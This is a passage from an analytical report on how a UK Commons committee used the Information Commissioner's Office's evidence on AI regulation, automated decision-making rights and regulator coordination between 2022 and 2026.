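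These criteria could help the invented claimant. An official who read the file carefully, but did not know how the software produced the score or that it might mix up tenants, would probably not meet them. The refusal would then count as solely automated, and the claimant could contest it. The ICO can therefore get part of what it wanted in 2022 by interpreting the existing category strictly. But even a strict interpretation would not cover a decision by an official who meets all five criteria and is still swayed by a bad score.

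Many organisations seem to misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's 2026 finding that many employers using automated recruitment tools "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". Several did not realise or acknowledge this, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). This supports the ICO's concern about decisions that are human only in name, but it also shows that much of the problem is poor compliance with existing rights.

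The privacy group EPIC told the ICO that the draft's narrow scope could leave a "massive loophole", in which a human presses a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. The five criteria should rule out that case, because pressing a button is not meaningful involvement. EPIC's other objection, that the ICO underestimates the burden of contesting a decision, is harder to answer. People must gather evidence, follow the right procedure and wait, perhaps without a service they depend on.

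The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations in force since 12 May 2026. In April the minister, Ian Murray, described such codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance" in a letter partly reproduced in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). Arnold & Porter expect the code to carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. These descriptions are consistent because a court can consider a code without treating every departure from it as a breach of the law.

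The regulations define automated decisions for the purposes of the code by reference to Article 22C, which excludes partly automated ones. They do not define AI, which Murray said was to give the regulator discretion over what to include. The code could therefore include advice on fairness and transparency when officials use AI scores, but it could not create a right to contest their decisions. In *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), the Information Commission, which had by then replaced the ICO, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

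## How did the committee use the ICO's evidence?

The committee cited the ICO's written evidence once across two reports, in a footnote that also names three other regulators. It agreed with the ICO on several points, but it had other sources for most of them, so the agreement does not show that the submission persuaded the committee.

### The interim report

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report on 31 August 2023. GAI0112 is number 43 of the 103 entries in the list of written evidence, but the committee did not cite it in any footnote. It named the ICO only once in the text, in paragraph 98, as a member of the DRCF.

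The committee cited only about a quarter of the submissions. It did not cite the ICO's, or the one from the government departments then responsible for AI policy. Members may still have used uncited submissions to prepare their questions to witnesses.

The omission is more surprising in the section on privacy (paragraphs 48 to 53), which is the ICO's own subject. The committee relied there on the Metropolitan Police, the National Physical Laboratory, the research body the Ada Lovelace Institute and the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Most of the section is about live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police said in May 2023 that the force had used it six times that year, with four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory said the software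 started to show bias against black people when the threshold for a match was low, but he believed the force had not been using such low thresholds. Big Brother Watch argued that the force often had, citing documents from 2017 and 2018.

Big Brother Watch also told the committee that police systems often failed to respect people's existing rights under data protection, equality and human rights law. The committee therefore heard about compliance with data protection law from campaigners, although the ICO, which enforces that law, had submitted an account of its own work. That account included the ICO's fine on Clearview AI, a facial recognition case that the committee did not mention.

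Timing may explain some of this, because the ICO sent its evidence too early to take account of ChatGPT. By the summer of 2023 ChatGPT dominated the debate, and the committee opened its interim report with a paragraph that ChatGPT had written.

### Agreement and disagreement

The committee called a sectoral approach "a sensible starting point" (paragraph 103). The ICO had also wanted existing regulators to do the work, but for a different reason. It thought there were already enough bodies, whereas the committee was worried about how long it would take to set up new ones. The committee's reason no longer applies once there is time to create a new regulator.

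The committee and the ICO both thought well of the DRCF. In its footnotes, the committee credited the praise to ADS, a trade body, and to the companies RELX and NCC Group. But it added that its twelve "challenges" of AI governance, which range from bias to existential risk, might need "a more well-developed central coordinating function". This suggests that the committee had less faith than the ICO in voluntary cooperation, but it does not contradict the ICO's advice against new bodies, because the White Paper had already put the central functions inside government and the ICO had welcomed them.

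In paragraph 104 the committee recommended a gap analysis, a review of whether regulators had the powers and resources to deal with AI. The ICO's evidence had left any review of regulation until there was proof of gaps, but the committee wanted the government to look for them. The committee probably took the idea from the White Paper, which had already listed gap analysis among the government's central functions.

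The committee and the ICO disagreed most clearly about legislation. The committee wanted "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the session of Parliament that began in November 2023 (paragraph 106), while the ICO had wanted guidance and monitoring first. The committee argued that the due regard duty the government had proposed for regulators would need a law. It also argued that if the UK passed nothing for three years, rules made elsewhere, such as the EU's AI Act, could become the standard and be hard to displace. A bill limited to the due regard duty would still have left existing regulators in charge, so the two positions were closer than they sound.

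The interim report does not include the ICO's proposal on partly automated decisions. Yet the committee said that people use AI's outputs to "inform, assist or augment" their activities (paragraph 16), which is how partly automated decisions come about. It had an example in the police evidence, where software flagged a face and officers then decided whether to make an arrest. The committee discussed the accuracy of the match and whether the police should use the technology at all, but not whether the person arrested should have a right to challenge the decision.

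### The hearing of October 2023

The committee questioned regulators in person on 25 October 2023 (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority appeared on the first panel. Information Commissioner John Edwards appeared on the second, with Kate Jones, chief executive of the DRCF, and Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority.

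Edwards was more confident than the ICO had been in its written evidence. Edwards said there was "in no sense, a regulatory lacuna" around recent developments in AI, and that the ICO was well placed to deal with them. The Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked whether the ICO had done the gap analysis the committee had recommended. It had not done one against the White Paper, but Edwards said it had worked closely with the government on the data protection bill then before Parliament and would have asked for any gaps to be filled. The ICO had found no gaps in its own oversight framework. Edwards did think a gap analysis of the whole economy was "a really important task".

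Ten months earlier, the ICO had told the same committee that people needed more safeguards when a human and a machine decide together. The bill did not provide them. Edwards's answer is consistent with that evidence if "gaps" means only gaps in the regulator's powers, which is what Bell had asked about. But the bill was the obvious place to add the safeguards, and Edwards did not raise them.

A later answer is harder to reconcile with the written evidence. Edwards said someone had raised concerns with the ICO about AI in local authorities and the Department for Work and Pensions. The ICO had looked into the concerns and found them "misconceived", because there was adequate human oversight and no automated decision-making. Edwards was offering human involvement as a reason not to worry, although the ICO's written evidence had treated it as an obstacle to challenging a decision. Good human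 oversight may well prevent bad decisions, but it doesn't help a claimant who has already received one.

Greg Clark, the committee's chair, was more interested in the DRCF, which he called "a kind of private members club by invitation and veto". He asked why the medicines regulator and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner were not in it. Jones replied that no other regulator had applied, and that a new member would need enough in common with the four existing members to justify the effort of coordination. Edwards added that each regulator also dealt directly with others outside the forum. An AI company might have to deal with up to 30 regulators, and Edwards thought a permanent body of that size would be unwieldy.

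These answers are reasonable for a forum about digital regulation in general, and Jones said the DRCF was not specifically an AI body. But the ICO had offered it to the committee as the way to meet the need for closer coordination on AI. Clark pointed out that the government was relying on existing regulators to coordinate, but most of them were not in the DRCF. Jones did not want the DRCF to become an "AI super-regulator" and saw central coordination as the government's job.

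The hearing also returned to facial recognition. The bill would have moved the work of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner to the ICO, and the SNP's Carol Monaghan thought this a strange time to abolish a specialist post. Edwards thought keeping the functions separate would be stranger, and promised to ringfence the resources. When Labour's Dawn Butler asked about wrongful identification, Edwards was not aware of anyone in the UK who had been detained because of it. Butler was "flabbergasted", since the committee had received evidence on the subject, and Clark suggested that Edwards write to the committee. The ICO sent further evidence on 9 November, and the committee published it on 22 November (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from the Information Commissioner’s Office in relation to further evidence requested*, 2023). The committee did not cite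 this letter in its final report.

The best evidence for the ICO's position came at the end, with its provisional notice against Snapchat over the risks the platform's use of AI posed to children's privacy. Edwards stressed that it was not a finding that Snapchat had broken the law. Clark called the notice one of the early uses of existing powers explicitly on AI, and noted that the ICO believed it already had the powers to act.

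### The government's reply

The government answered the interim report on 16 November 2023, in a document the committee published as its First Special Report (HC 248). The government declined to bring in a bill because it wanted to learn about the capabilities and risks of AI models while considering what to do, "rather than rushing to legislate". In December Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, told the committee that there would be no AI bill before the general election, although "every Government will have to legislate eventually".

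The committee got more of what it wanted in February 2024, when the government responded to the consultation on its White Paper. The government promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits, and to set up a steering committee of officials and key regulators. It also announced £10 million to build regulators' AI expertise. It said that any future law on the most capable general-purpose models would depend on whether voluntary measures and existing powers could control the risks. The government was now closer to the ICO than to the committee on when to legislate.

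### The one citation

UK Parliament published the committee's final report on 28 May 2024. In paragraph 38 the committee wrote that four regulators had called themselves "well-placed to respond to the growing use of AI in their respective sectors". Footnote 55 cites the written evidence of all four, including GAI0112.

The ICO's 2022 evidence only loosely supports the committee's sentence about the "growing" use of AI. The ICO had called its own role "central and effective" and the legal framework fit for purpose, so the committee did not misrepresent its general view. But the ICO wrote before most of that growth. The other three submissions are not in the interim report's list, so they are newer than the ICO's, which dates from December 2022. The ICO also does not regulate a particular sector. Edwards's oral evidence, given seven months earlier, would have been a better source because it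 used almost the same words.

The citation also leaves out the ICO's reservations about coordination and partly automated decisions. The committee acknowledged the regulators' confidence before making its own case. It quoted Dame Melanie Dawes, chief executive of Ofcom, who supported having the government look for gaps, and then repeated its call for a gap analysis. It used the ICO's written evidence only to report a view that it did not think settled the matter.

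### Other ICO material in the final report

The committee drew more on the ICO's statements since 2022. In the privacy part of chapter 8, it cited Edwards's oral evidence that developers and users of AI had been made aware of their duties under data protection law. It also quoted the ICO's April 2024 strategy on AI, which traced many of the risks to the use of personal data. This was also the main argument of the 2022 evidence, but the committee took it from the newer document.

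The committee then recommended that "sectoral regulators" publish detailed guidance on balancing privacy against the benefits of AI, and punish or ban uses that get the balance wrong. This matches the ICO's preference for guidance, but the ICO enforces data protection law in every sector rather than regulating a single one. The committee did not explain how the ICO's guidance would fit with guidance from the sectoral regulators.

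The committee went further on transparency than the ICO's 2022 evidence had. The government had decided to make its Algorithmic Transparency Standard compulsory for departments. The committee wanted to extend this requirement, from January 2025, to all the public bodies that departments sponsor, but it cited no ICO evidence for this.

Paragraph 161 of the committee's report, in a part about access to data, comes closest to the ICO's proposal on partly automated decisions. The committee wrote, without giving a source, that trained humans should always review algorithmic decisions in areas such as insurance and recruitment, and that the people affected "should have the right to challenge these decisions".

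Under the law at the time, these two recommendations conflicted. If a trained human properly reviewed every decision, none of them would be solely automated, and Article 22 would give nobody a right to contest them. The right to challenge could work only if it also covered partly automated decisions, as the ICO had proposed. The committee seems to have reached the ICO's position without noticing that it required a change in the law. Citing the ICO's evidence would have made the need for that change clear.

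The committee also wanted a human to check every such decision, whereas the ICO supported letting organisations automate more of them, with safeguards. But elsewhere in the report, the committee doubted that a human in the loop could always cope with a complex model. It accepted that some models would remain unexplainable and told regulators to focus on testing their outputs. The ICO had wanted people to be able to find out which features a system prioritised. Testing can show that a recruitment tool is biased overall, but a rejected applicant will not learn from it why the tool marked them down.

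### Powers, coordination and money

The committee welcomed the promised gap analysis but noted that there was no time to act on it before the election. It asked the next government to publish the results and introduce any legislation needed to close the gaps.

On coordination, the Commons committee wanted the government's new steering committee to give regulators guidance and, "where necessary, direction" when their remits overlapped, while respecting their independence. The Commons committee also asked for proposals on joint investigations, easier referrals between regulators, and more information sharing. The ICO had favoured closer cooperation, but direction goes further than that. In its reply to the White Paper, the ICO had insisted that regulators write the guidance themselves, and it is hard to see how a committee with government members could direct the ICO on data protection law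 without compromising its independence.

The committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient". An equal split among the 14 regulators that the government had asked to publish their plans for AI would give each about £714,000. The committee compared that share with Microsoft's annual UK turnover, of which it is about 0.0085%. The comparison does not show how much a regulator needs, which depends on its work and not on the size of the companies it regulates. Dawes's evidence was more useful. The Treasury had held Ofcom's budget flat in cash terms for years, and Dawes said Ofcom would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI. The committee recommended more money, to be agreed with the regulators, and suggested a levy on industry.

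The committee also softened its position on legislation. Instead of calling for a bill in the next session, it said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if existing law, regulators and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It asked for quarterly reviews and clear criteria for deciding when to act. This was much closer to the ICO's 2022 advice. But by then the government had refused to legislate and an election was weeks away, which explains the change at least as well as anything the ICO had written.

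### What became of the recommendations

According to UK Parliament, the inquiry closed on the day the final report came out. Parliament dissolved two days later, and the election in July brought in a new government. In January 2026, UK Parliament's list of government responses to the inquiry still contained only the reply to the interim report.

The government does not appear to have published the gap analysis, and at least one of the gaps the committee found remains. At the October 2023 hearing, Clark pressed Dawes on deepfakes, and Dawes conceded that Ofcom had no general power over misinformation. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom gave much the same answer to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026.

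Coordination has changed little in the respect that bothered Clark, because the DRCF still had only four members in 2026.

Parliament had not passed a general AI law by early December 2026. It changed data protection law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the Act did not include the safeguards the ICO had proposed for partly automated decisions.
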